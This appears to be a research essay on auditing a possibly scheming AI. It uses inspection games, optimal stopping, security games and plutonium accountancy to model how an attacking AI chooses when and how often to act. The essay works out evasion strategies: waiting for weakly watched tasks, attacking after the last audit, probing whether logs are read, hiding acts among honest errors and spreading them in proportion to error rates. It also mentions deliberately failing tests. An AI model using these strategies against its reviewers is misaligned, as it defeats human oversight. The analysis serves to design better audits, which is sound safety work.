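This could apply to an AI that wants to avoid retraining, since any catch, early or late, might lead to retraining. The penalty changes little for auditors, however. Giving every task an equal chance of being audited still caps the AI's probability of winning at C(N−k, B)/C(N, B), however large the penalty is. A company that cares only about preventing the catastrophe can therefore keep choosing audits at random, and the penalty can only help, by making some attackers give up.

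### When a catch does not end the game

The mathematician Minoru Sakaguchi studied a version in which play continues after a catch, and each catch only reduces the violator's payoff. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) presents his 1977 game as one in which the violator must commit all k acts. The equilibrium rates are the same as those derived above. The violator acts with probability equal to acts left divided by tasks left, and the inspector inspects with probability equal to inspections left divided by tasks left.

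The results are very different, though, depending on what the company does after a catch. With 100 tasks and ten audits, if the game continues after a catch, auditors catch two of 20 acts on average and 18 succeed, while with 40 acts they catch four and 36 succeed. If the game ends at the first catch, going from 20 necessary successes to 40 cuts the AI's chance of winning from 0.095 to 0.004. Two AIs could therefore attack at the same rate under the same audits, and one would almost certainly fail while nine-tenths of the other's acts would succeed.

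Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, generalised Sakaguchi's result using the example of a firm with several truckloads of toxic waste. Each day the firm may dump one load in the river, which costs one unit if an inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. Disposing of a load legally costs a fixed fraction of a unit. Under one way of treating the loads left at the end, the firm's expected cost is the cost for a single load multiplied by the number of loads, so the value again grows linearly in the number of acts.

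Under another assumption, which Ferguson and Melolidakis consider more natural, the firm always pays for the legal disposal of any load it doesn't dump. Suppose there are 20 loads, 20 days and one inspection, and legal disposal costs half a unit. The inspector should then use the inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. Using it that early leaves the firm free to dump on every later day, but the firm faces the same situation tomorrow however it disposes of today's load, so it compares only today's costs. A 50% risk of losing one unit matches the half-unit cost of legal disposal.

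The example shows that B/N is not a universal rule, but the difference here is small. If the inspector picked the day at random instead, the firm's expected bill would be 0.975 units, compared with just under one unit in equilibrium.

For a company deciding how many tasks to audit, the details of Sakaguchi's game also matter much less than whether play continues after a catch. In a 1994 version, the violator may hold back some acts. Avenhaus and Krieger call the optimal strategies of the two versions totally different, and the formulas certainly are. But with ten tasks, two audits and three acts, the violator's first attack rate is 26% if it may hold back acts and 30% if it may not, and the audit rates are 18% and 20% respectively.

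### Announcing the audit plan

So far neither side has known the other's plan for certain. Maschler asked what happens if the inspector announces its inspection probabilities and is bound by them, which game theorists call inspector leadership. A random device that both sides can verify, such as a roulette wheel, then determines which tasks are inspected, so the violator still doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

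An announcement helps an inspector who dislikes catching violations, because a catch means deterrence has failed. Suppose the inspector has one audit for two tasks. The inspector loses one unit from an undetected violation and half a unit from a detected one, while the violator gains one unit from an undetected violation and loses one from a detected one. Without an announcement, the inspector audits the first task with probability 1/3, the violator attacks it with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3.

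Now suppose the inspector announces the same probability of 1/3 for auditing the first task. The violator is indifferent between attacking and behaving on that task, but it would strictly prefer to behave if the probability were slightly higher, so it behaves. One time in three, the inspector audits the first task, and the violator then attacks the second unobserved. Otherwise the inspector audits the second task and the violator behaves again. The inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3, and the violator's expected gain stays at 1/3.

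*Recursive Inspection Games* proves the same pattern for k violations: the violator complies while any inspections remain and commits its violations once they have run out. This helps a treaty inspector, who would otherwise have to deal with frequent violations, but it does much less for a company worried about one catastrophe. In the version where the AI gains only from the last success, an AI that follows this pattern wins exactly when at least k tasks remain after the last audit. The probability of that is still C(N−k, B)/C(N, B), so the announcement changes when the AI attacks but not how often it wins.

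It has also made the audit record useless as evidence. With 100 tasks and ten audits, the last audit falls on about the 92nd task on average. An AI that needs one success could do honest work until the last audit and attack immediately afterwards. Every audit would come back clean, and the AI would still win 90% of the time.

With a fixed number of audits, the AI can know it is safe once the last audit has passed. Von Stengel mentions, as a possible extension, a treaty that fixes an overall frequency of inspections with a public random device. If auditors review each task independently with probability q, as a company does when it sends a random 5% of activity for review, there is no safe period. The AI's chance of winning is then (1 − q)^k, which is slightly higher than with a fixed number of audits. For q = 0.1 and k = 20, it is 0.12 instead of 0.095. If the AI can count audits, removing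 the safe period seems worth this increase.

Announcements are more useful when checks can raise false alarms. Avenhaus shows that if checks sometimes accuse an honest party, and false accusations harm the inspector, honest behaviour stops being an equilibrium. An inspector who expected honesty would prefer not to check, and the other side would then cheat. But if the inspector can credibly announce how readily checks will raise an alarm, the right setting makes compliance the other side's best response. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time. Field evidence is needed to show whether real people respond to announced audits this way.

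### What the k/N result assumes

Assuming that audits never miss has little effect on the attack rate. For a single violation, Avenhaus and Krieger show that if inspectors miss so often that the violator gains on average even from an inspected violation, the violator acts with probability one divided by the number of tasks left. With no penalty, any chance of a miss is enough. An extension to larger k can be derived from the two random draws. If an audit recognises a harmful act with probability d and the auditor learns nothing from a miss, every set of k tasks remains equally risky, so r is still k/N. Only the attacker's chance of winning changes. With N = 100, B = 10 and d = 0.8, it rises from 0.90 to 0.92 at k = 1, from 0.58 to 0.65 at k = 5 and from 0.095 to 0.16 at k = 20.

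The model also assumes that every unaudited attempt succeeds. If half of them failed, an AI that needed 20 successes would have to make about 40 attempts, and its attack rate would roughly double.

The assumption that all opportunities are alike matters more, because in real work some tasks offer far better chances of doing harm than others. Avenhaus describes earlier work on arms control in which inspectors divide their effort among groups of sites. The best plan puts more inspections where violators gain more, and violations concentrate there too. An AI with five excellent opportunities among 100 would favor those five, so an auditor who spread audits evenly over all 100 would waste most of them.

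Auditors must also keep their choices secret until the AI has acted. The city treasurer of Munich complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the city's fares and fines were roughly in line with the equilibrium rate of checks, and suggested one possible explanation, that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. An AI that could tell audited tasks from unaudited ones would win at any k up to N − B, however well the auditors had randomised their schedule.

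This game also assumes that a catch stops the AI at once and that each audit is judged separately. As in the race model, a response delay would favour faster attacks and pooled tests would favour slower ones, so the AI's best rate could be above k/N with a delay and below it with pooled tests.

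## When one success is enough

The k/N result treats every task as equally good for an attack. But an AI may edit a public help page one day and install software on the company's servers the next. When s and c differ between tasks, the attacker must choose which tasks to use as well as how many, and an attacker that needs only one success can be very selective.

### When to act and when to wait

As in the race model, suppose that reviews finish before execution and that the first catch ends the deployment. The AI can see s and c for the current task, but not for future tasks. Let V(k) be its chance of winning from the next opportunity on if it still needs k successes, so V(0) = 1.

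If the AI skips the present task, its chance of winning is V(k). If it makes an attempt, it succeeds with probability u and then has a chance of V(k−1). With probability c, reviewers catch it and it loses. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the chance stays at V(k). An attempt is therefore at least as good as skipping if

uV(k−1) + (1 − u − c)V(k) ≥ V(k).

Since g = u/(u + c), this short derivation reduces to a rule:

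act if g ≥ V(k)/V(k−1).

The ratio on the right is the threshold an opportunity must meet. For k = 1 the threshold is V(1), so the AI should act only if its chance of success on this task is at least as high as its chance if it waits.

People selling a house face a similar choice. *Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter on the mathematics of stopping, describes a seller who receives offers one at a time, pays a fixed cost for each, and can't go back to a rejected offer. The seller should take the first offer that is at least as large as the expected return from continuing. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller should wait for an offer of at least 0.9 when each offer costs 0.005, or at least 0.6 when each costs 0.08.

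Suppose an AI has 100 tasks and s = 1, so that g = 1 − c. Each task has a 5% chance of being weakly watched, with g = 0.95, and is otherwise well watched, with g = 0.6. An AI that needs one success should wait for a weakly watched task. If none comes, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, it acts on the last task anyway. With this strategy, it acts exactly once and wins 94.8% of the time.

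An AI that needs 20 successes can't be so selective. Typically only five of the 100 tasks are weakly watched, so 15 of its acts must fall on well-watched ones, and its chance of winning is 0.95^5 × 0.6^15, or about 0.0004. Averaging over all possible numbers of weakly watched tasks raises this to 0.00065, because deployments occasionally have ten or more such tasks, which makes winning much more likely.

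| k | Bar with 100 tasks to come | Chance of winning over 100 tasks | Average number of acts on well-watched tasks if reviewers catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.827 | 0.587 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.098 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.00065 | 15 |

Suppose an unexpected task with g = 0.8 turns up early. An AI that needs one or five successes should let it pass, but one that needs ten should attack. At k = 20, the threshold for attacking is so close to 0.6 that the AI loses almost nothing by acting on well-watched tasks from the start. A larger k lowers the threshold and raises the attack rate.

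The bar also falls as tasks run out, because there is less to wait for. An AI that knows when its deployment will end can stay patient until nearly the last task, but one that might be switched off at any moment cannot. *Applications. Markov Models* mentions a version of the house problem in which a random deadline forces the seller to stop. If the tasks in the example have no fixed end but there is a 1% chance after each one that the deployment is over, the AI still waits, and its chance of winning falls to 80%. Above about 2.8% per task, waiting no longer helps, so the AI acts on the first task it gets, which is usually well watched, and wins 62% of the time. A company that replaces its models at unpredictable times therefore makes a patient attacker accept worse openings, although an attack may then come sooner.

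### Average coverage and the gap

In the example, reviewers would catch an attempt on a randomly chosen task 38% of the time. The attacker that needs one success loses only about 5% of the time, because it doesn't choose at random.

The gap between average coverage and real protection can be larger still. Suppose c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that reviewers would catch half of all attempts made at random. By the same calculation, an attacker that needs one success wins 86% of the time when it can choose among ten tasks as they arrive, and 98% of the time with 100. A longer deployment gives it a better chance of finding a task with very low coverage, even though average coverage stays the same.

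If reviewers could move their effort freely between tasks, they could make every task equally risky for the attacker, with c at about 0.38. The attacker would then gain nothing by waiting, and its chance of winning would fall from 95% to 62% with no extra audits. Auditing tasks at random does not achieve this because it equalises only q, so the attacker can still look for tasks where d is low because a harmful act is hard to recognise.

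At the audit fractions companies actually use, though, the attacker hardly needs a gap in coverage, because c can't exceed q on any task. Differences in coverage start to matter once reviewers catch a sizeable share of attempts on some tasks.

Game theorists have studied how to spread guards over unequal targets, partly because police and security agencies use the answers. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes one system that assigns checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and another that assigns air marshals to flights. In the simplest case, the attacker picks one target. The defender should then guard the attractive targets until each offers the attacker the same expected return, and leave unguarded any target that offers less than that even without guards.

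*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with seven sites, where a violation is worth 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 to the violator, respectively. Each unit of inspection at a site lowers that value by one. The inspector should put the first five units into the first site, which lowers its value to 25, then split the next ten equally between the first two sites, which lowers both to 20. This continues until, at 122 units, the violator has nothing to gain at any site.

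Deutsch and colleagues then limit how much of the budget the inspector can use at two of the sites. The fourth site can take only eight units, so a violation there is always worth at least 10. Once the inspector has brought the other attractive sites down to 10, which takes 55 units in all, a larger budget achieves nothing. Reviewers of AI work face a similar limit on any task where even a careful review misses some harmful acts. If d is 0.8 on such a task, an attacker has a one-in-five chance of going undetected however many reviews the company pays for, and only a better method of review can reduce that chance.

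Catches can also be a misleading measure of success. In the seven-site example, the inspector's payoff counts only the credit for inspected violations. When the budget passes five units, the violator begins to use the second site, which the inspector has barely covered. The credit drops from 50 to 33 and doesn't recover until the budget reaches 7.5. The violator's gain falls steadily as the budget grows, so an inspector who worked for credit would turn down a budget increase that makes violations less profitable.

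### Ranking tasks by potential harm

Tasks differ in what an attacker could do with them and in how closely reviewers watch them. Suppose a company can fully review two of ten tasks before they are carried out. An attack would do 100 units of harm on one task, 40 on either of two others, and 5 on any of the remaining seven. A full review always reveals a harmful act, and the AI can attack once.

If the company picks two tasks at random, each has a 20% chance of review, so an attack on the most dangerous one does 80 units of expected harm. If it always reviews the most dangerous task and one of the two middling ones, the AI attacks the other and does 40 units for certain. The formula from Korzhyk and colleagues does better. Let E be the expected harm that the AI can achieve. A task with potential harm h should then be reviewed with probability

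1 − E/h,

or never, if h is below E. With two reviews to spend, E comes to 16.7. The company reviews the most dangerous task 83% of the time and each of the middling ones 58% of the time, and it ignores the other seven. So it should rank tasks by potential harm but keep the final choice random. The ranking has to reflect what a task makes possible, such as access to passwords or to the model's weights, because an attacker can hide a serious act in a task that looks routine.

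This plan suits an attacker that acts once. An AI that could attack all seven minor tasks would do 35 units of harm without any review. Another example from Korzhyk and colleagues has two targets and one guard. An attacker that can strike only one target always chooses the first, so the guard belongs there. If the attacker can strike both, the guard should move to the second target, where protection prevents more harm.

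With k = 1, all of this depends on review before execution, since a later review would only find out who caused the catastrophe.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that reviewers audit n tasks at random and find nothing. If a share x of all tasks contains a harmful act that they would recognise, the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)^n. This drops to 5% when nx is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. At 95% confidence, then, a clean record excludes only rates above about

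3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates it with a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which excludes rates above 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so on this evidence alone the new one could still cause them twelve times as often.

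In the deployment of 10,000 tasks, 200 clean audits would rule out attack rates above 1.5% if audits recognised every harmful act. They recognise only 80%, so the limit is 1.9%, or about 190 harmful acts. This limit is useful against an AI that needs 200 successes, but not against one that plans a single act, which the audits would miss 98.4% of the time.

Such a record should do little to reassure anyone. Suppose reviewers initially put a 10% probability on the AI being an attacker that will act once. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, they should still put it at 9.9% after 200 clean audits. If the suspected attacker would instead act on 200 tasks, the same record should lower their probability from 10% to 0.4%.

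Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the audits cover the whole deployment. An AI waiting for a good opportunity may have done nothing wrong so far, so even a complete audit of its past work would find nothing. The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability, and that probability isn't constant when an attacker chooses when to act.

Small tests give weak evidence about rare failures, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tests each robot skill in 100 episodes and fails any skill that triggers a single safety abort. After a test with no aborts, the upper confidence limit on the abort rate is still 3.6% (slightly more than 3/n, because the paper uses a two-sided interval), and a skill that aborts 1% of the time passes 37% of the time. Four skills near the pass mark had one, one, four and two aborts in their tests. On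 300 new layouts, their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3% and 4%, and the paper concludes that one of the failures was probably bad luck.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem about tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any maximum number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter scorer who also flags borderline answers will record more events, which can make a category of harm testable again. Auditors could do the same by counting suspicious preparations as well as completed acts.

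The paper also considers a model that adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. All the tests then reveal only that strategy, so combining many sources of evidence adds less than it seems to.

The number of failed tests needed to show that an AI agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task depends heavily on how many steps the task has. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that start an agent at each step of a task and record whether it gets through. It calculates how many failures in a row would certify that the agent is unlikely to complete the whole task in a given number of attempts. By the paper's formula, certifying with 95% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing a single-step task in 100 attempts requires about 30,000 consecutive failures. The same certification requires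 32 for a four-step task in which any failure sends the agent back to the beginning.

These certificates concern what an agent can do, and they hold only if its chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests do not check this assumption. An AI that deliberately failed the tests would break it.

Developers can learn more from a test than how many queries passed without a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, even if that probability is tiny. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can forecast the risk for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This improves on the rule of three if the model behaves the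 same way in testing and deployment. It seems less likely to work on a model that waits for a situation the test never included.

Prior knowledge matters more than usual when there are no findings. Winkler and colleagues calculate that if doctors expected the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, seeing no reactions in the 167 patients would let them conclude with 95% probability that its reaction rate is below 0.11%, instead of below 1.8%. Reviewers with good independent reasons to trust an AI can similarly believe that its attack rate is far below 3/n, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the audits.

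A long clean record can also mislead reviewers about the first alarm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. A cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate, 3/13,000, gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a realistic estimate gives about 5%. Reviewers who overestimate their own false-alarm rate out of caution would likewise be too quick to dismiss the first sign of an attack.

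### An attacker that misjudges its openings

The analysis so far assumes that the AI knows exactly how closely reviewers watch each task. A real attacker might not, and it could mistake a well-watched task for a poorly watched one. This is a serious objection to the idea that the attacker will wait for the best moment. An AI that needs only one success has no chance to practise, whereas one that needs 20 can learn something about the reviewers from each act they miss.

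If the AI is uncertain about u and c, it should use its average estimates of them to calculate g, because the value of an attempt depends only on the average probabilities of success and of being caught. This pulls its estimate of g for a promising task towards the value for ordinary tasks.

In the earlier example, one task in twenty is weakly watched. If 90% of those tasks look weak to the AI, but so do 10% of the well-watched ones, then only 32% of the tasks that look weak really are, because well-watched tasks are so much more common. An attempt on a task that looks weak succeeds 71% of the time instead of 95%, and the bar for k = 1 also falls to 0.71. The AI still waits for a task that looks weak, but it waits about seven tasks on average instead of 20, and it is caught much more often.

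If only 1% of the closely watched tasks look neglected, the AI's chance of winning recovers to 89%. The reviewers therefore benefit a good deal if the AI can't tell how closely they watch a task, and benefit more if some closely watched tasks look neglected.

The AI may also not know how good openings get, and so whether a decent one is worth taking. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, propose a rule for this problem that uses only the rank of each offer among those seen so far. It does worse than a rule based on full knowledge, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. So in a long deployment, the AI's not knowing how good openings get protects the company much less than misleading signs do.

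An uncertain attacker could investigate before it acts. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) analyses a searcher who can either pay to look inside a box or take it unopened and risk disappointment. For an AI, looking might mean testing whether anyone reads a particular log, with the risk that reviewers notice the test taking the place of the payment.

Suppose the AI can probe any task that looks weakly watched and learn for certain whether it is, and suitable tasks don't run out. If each probe has a 1% risk of getting the AI caught, probing raises its chance of winning from 71% to 92%. At a 5% risk, its chance of winning is 82%, and above about 9.7%, it does better by attacking without probing. The AI needs about three probes on average to find a task that really is weakly watched, so reviewers who treat probes as attack attempts get several chances to catch an AI that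 intends to do harm only once.

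## When many small successes are needed

An AI that needs hundreds of successes has to act often, because there won't be enough good openings to wait for. How much risk this creates for the AI depends on what an auditor can conclude from a single harmful act.

Nobody installs a hidden back door by accident, so finding even one in an audit is conclusive evidence of an attack. An attacker that needs many such acts is therefore likely to be caught. If reviewers audit 2% of tasks and never miss a back door in the tasks they audit, the probability that every act escapes detection is 0.13 for 100 acts, as in the race model, and 0.00004 for 500.

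Other acts look like honest mistakes, such as a mislabelled column in a table or a software test that skips an awkward case. Of 500 such acts, the same reviewers would find about ten, and only a pooled test would show that something was wrong.

### How many acts can hide among honest errors

Let f be the honest error rate, the share of tasks in which an audit would find an innocent mistake. Reviewers who audit qN tasks should expect fqN errors from an honest AI. The actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(fqN) if errors are rare and independent. Reviewers who want few false alarms will investigate only if the count exceeds fqN by more than z standard deviations.

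Now suppose that the AI adds m harmful acts. On average, qm of them turn up in audits. The count reaches the alarm level when qm = z√(fqN), and dividing by q gives

m = z√(fN/q).

This derivation assumes that an audit always detects a harmful act as some kind of error. If audits detect only a fraction d of the harmful acts they examine, the AI can hide 1/d times as many.

In a deployment of 100,000 tasks with q = 2%, f = 1% and z = 3, reviewers audit 2,000 tasks. They expect 20 honest errors, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so they raise the alarm at 34. The formula gives m = 670. If each act were conclusive evidence instead, the attacker would go undetected only if all 670 acts escaped audit, which would happen about once in a million deployments.

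An attacker that commits 670 acts has about a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, so a cautious attacker would stay well below that number. The chance is about 3% with 200 acts, 15% with 400, and 65% with 800. Over most of this range, doubling the number of acts multiplies the risk by four or five. An honest AI would set off the alarm about once in 400 deployments.

The number of acts that can go undetected grows with the square root of N, so a longer deployment allows more of them, but they make up a smaller share of the work.

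| Tasks | Audits at 2% | Honest errors expected in audits | Harmful acts that can hide | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2 | 212 | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 671 | 0.67% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 2,121 | 0.21% |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 6,708 | 0.07% |

Whether a long deployment helps the attacker therefore depends on what the catastrophe requires. If it takes 1,000 harmful acts, however much other work the AI does, those acts would stand out among 100,000 tasks, but by the formula the AI can hide them once the deployment passes about 220,000. If the AI instead has to corrupt 0.5% of all the work, perhaps because people judge a research field by the bulk of its results, it can hide that share only in deployments of up to 180,000 tasks.

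Both results assume that reviewers keep auditing 2% of the work. If they can do only 2,000 audits however much the AI does, then q falls as N rises, and the formula becomes m = zN√(f/B). The hidden share stays at 0.67% as N grows, so the AI can hide 6,700 acts in a million tasks instead of 2,121. A fixed number of audits may be the more realistic case, since an AI's output can grow much faster than the number of people who check it.

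The square-root growth lasts only as long as almost no single audit can provide conclusive evidence, so even a little such evidence helps the reviewers. Suppose that one audited act in 20 leaves proof of intent, such as a revealing note in the agent's working files, so that each act has a 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker outright. An AI that commits 671 acts avoids exposure about half the time, but one that commits 6,708 avoids it in only about one in 800 deployments.

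### The lowest sufficient rate

With a pooled test, every unnecessary act adds to the count. The AI should therefore make only as many attempts as it needs, which is k/s on average, and its best attack rate is

r = k/(sN).

The optimal rate is the k/N rate of the inspection game, adjusted for attempts that fail. An AI that needs 200 successes and succeeds half the time should attack on about 0.4% of 100,000 tasks, or about 400 tasks. If it can't see its results, it needs a margin, and about 440 attempts would give it a 97% chance of reaching 200 successes. Finding acts that always succeed would cut the attempts it needs from 400 to 200, and the risk of an alarm from 15% to 3%.

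Unlike the random audits in the inspection game, a pooled test gives the AI a reason to spread out its attempts if reviewers also check shorter periods. Suppose they test the 100,000 tasks in ten separate batches. The AI can hide 212 acts in a batch of 10,000 tasks, so packing 671 acts into one batch would almost certainly set off the alarm. If it spread the 671 acts evenly, they would add only about 1.3 audited errors to the two that reviewers expect in each batch.

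But if reviewers test only the separate batches and never the total, the AI can hide 212 acts in each, or 2,121 altogether, which is √10 times as many as a single test of the whole record would allow. Short tests catch bursts, but they are worse at catching an attacker that spreads its acts out over time.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have studied this problem in detail. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, handles the metal in solutions and powders, so inspectors can't count it. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) describes how they instead calculate the "book inventory", the amount that should be there. They take the amount in the plant at the start of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out. They then compare the result with a new measurement, and the shortfall is the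 "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The MUF is rarely exactly zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, because of measurement error.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. A thief can take that much in one inventory period (an abrupt diversion) or take a little in each of many periods (a protracted diversion). A thief who takes 100 grams at a time needs 80 successes, and each theft looks like measurement error.

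Butler, Cronin and colleagues (2013), in *Decision Analysis Methods For the Analysis of Nuclear Terrorism Threats*, work through a small example of protracted theft with invented numbers. An inventory check catches a thief who steals once with probability 0.7 and one who steals twice with probability 0.91. If each theft had an independent chance of being caught, the probability for three thefts would be 0.973, but they raise it to 0.99 because a run of low readings would make guards suspicious even if every reading was within the normal range. The thief does best to steal three times if there is no check and twice if there is one. Unlike an attacker that must reach a fixed number of successes, k, this thief can settle for a smaller weapon.

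The physicist Marvin Miller argued in 1990 that accountancy could not detect the theft of a significant quantity of plutonium, defined as eight kilograms, from a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, restates and updates the argument. Miller considered the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium the plant would process each year, while measurement errors at such plants were about 1%.

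The IAEA calculated the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect as E = 3.29σA, where σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. The agency wanted a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29. With a yearly inventory, E came to 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. By the same statistics, a theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 6.2%.

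Miller accepted that better measurements or more frequent balances could change his conclusion. He found that a plant with weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity (8 kilograms). Weekly inventories might still miss a protracted theft, because 8 kilograms over a year is only about 150 grams a week, roughly a tenth of the measurement error if that error is 1% of the week's plutonium. Lyman adds that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while it runs. He also notes that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1% in 2001.

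The industry was more confident. In 2001, officials from the British operator BNFL and the European safeguards agency Euratom said that near-real-time accountancy, which draws up frequent balances from such estimates, was fully operational at the Thorp plant in England. Four years later, BNFL discovered that a broken pipe there had leaked about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Still, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning, the accounting staff were the first to notice the loss, eight months after the leak began.

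Miller's figures cover only accountancy. Inspectors also use cameras and other surveillance, so the figures don't prove that anyone could remove 8 kilograms undetected. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, was a critic of plutonium fuel, but the statistical point doesn't depend on his views. It applies to any large flow of work in which the dangerous amount is smaller than the ordinary error.

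### One long balance or many short ones

Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that more frequent balances don't raise the detection probability an inspector can guarantee, even though each balance covers less material and so has a smaller error. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) restates the result. For a given loss and false-alarm rate, the inspector gets the highest guaranteed probability of detection by testing the overall balance and ignoring all the inventories in between.

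The proof relies on a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. A test of the total depends only on the total loss, so the thief gains nothing by rearranging the thefts. If the thief spreads the thefts in one particular way, no test beats the test of the total. The thief does this by taking most in the periods whose balances are least certain, so that no period's loss stands out from its measurement error. If all periods are alike and independent, the thief takes the same amount in each.

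An AI attacker could follow the same rule across types of work. Suppose half its tasks are programming, with an honest error rate of 1%, and half are literature summaries, with a rate of 4%. If harmful acts are equally useful in both, the AI should commit about four-fifths of them in the summaries. "Spread evenly" therefore means in proportion to honest errors, which is the same as evenly over time only if the error rate is constant.

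Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, reach a similar result by treating the whole contest as a game. Their plant operator gains nothing from taking less than a critical mass and nothing extra from taking more, which is the same all-or-nothing reward as in a catastrophe that needs k successes. The inspector can raise an alarm after the first of two periods or at the end of the second. If neither side cares when detection happens and the operator can't change plans halfway, the game has an equilibrium in which the inspector tests only the total shortfall at the end, however large the first period's shortfall is. If the two periods are equally uncertain, the operator takes half the critical mass in each.

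These assumptions suit slow damage that people can still reverse at the end of the year, but they fit abrupt theft poorly because the thief may have built the weapon by then. Avenhaus describes the conflict between being sure to detect a diversion and detecting it quickly, and recommends different tests for slow and abrupt diversion.

Avenhaus and colleagues compared such tests on a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, with 60 balances, each covering five working days. One test adds up all the shortfalls so far. Another compares each new balance with a forecast based on the earlier ones and adds up the differences. Both have a total false-alarm probability of 5%.

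| Loss | Detected by the running total | Detected by comparison with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 6–9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg spread almost evenly over all 60 periods | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg spread almost evenly over all 60 periods | 90% | 26% |

The forecasting test detects sudden losses very well but can barely detect steady ones. If a thief steals the same amount every period from the start, the earlier balances already reflect the theft, so the forecasts include it. The running total detects only very large losses, but spreading the theft over more periods doesn't help a thief avoid it.

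Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available test at once, because the false alarms would get out of control. But two tests can split the allowed false-alarm rate. By their formula, a single test of the final total has a 94% chance of detecting an evenly spread loss of 500 kilograms. Halving its false-alarm rate to make room for a second test lowers that chance only to 90%. Reviewers of AI work could likewise run two tests, one comparing each week's errors with those of recent weeks and one checking the total since the start.

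### When nobody knows the honest error rate

The model plant also shows a weakness in the square-root formula. For one period, the balance is uncertain by about 4 kilograms. Over 60 periods, random errors partly cancel and alone would leave the total uncertain by about 6 kilograms. But the model assumes that nobody recalibrates the instruments, so an instrument that reads slightly high does so every time. These systematic errors don't cancel, and they raise the total's uncertainty to 154 kilograms.

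The corresponding error in auditing AI work is a wrong value of f. If reviewers believe that 1% of an honest AI's tasks contain mistakes and the true figure is 0.9%, the AI can add 100 harmful acts per 100,000 tasks without raising the count above what they expect. Let ε be the standard deviation of their uncertainty about f. Adding this to the chance variation gives, by the same derivation as before,

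m = z√(fN/q + ε²N²).

With ε = 0.1 percentage points, the number of acts the AI can hide rises only from 671 to 735 in a deployment of 100,000 tasks, but from 6,708 to about 31,000 in a deployment of ten million. Because the second term grows in proportion to N, the share of tasks in which it can hide an act never falls below zε, which is 0.3% here. An AI that needs to corrupt only 0.2% of the work could do so undetected in a deployment of any length.

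Reviewers therefore need a good estimate of f, and the AI's own record is a poor source for one. If an AI has attacked at a steady rate since its first day, its attacks are already part of the baseline, as the steady thief's thefts were in the forecasting test. Work by people, or by an AI that reviewers have separate reasons to trust, gives a safer comparison if the tasks are similar.

Sometimes reviewers don't need to know f. Suppose an AI doing safety research wants to make a dangerous method look safe. Its deliberate errors all favour that conclusion, whereas honest errors should favour each side about equally. Reviewers can subtract the number of audited errors against the conclusion from the number in favour of it. For an honest AI, the difference should be close to zero whatever f is, again with a standard deviation of √(fqN). This gives the same threshold of z√(fN/q), but without the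 term for uncertainty about f. The AI could restore the balance by adding errors in the other direction, but those would cancel the effect of its original errors.

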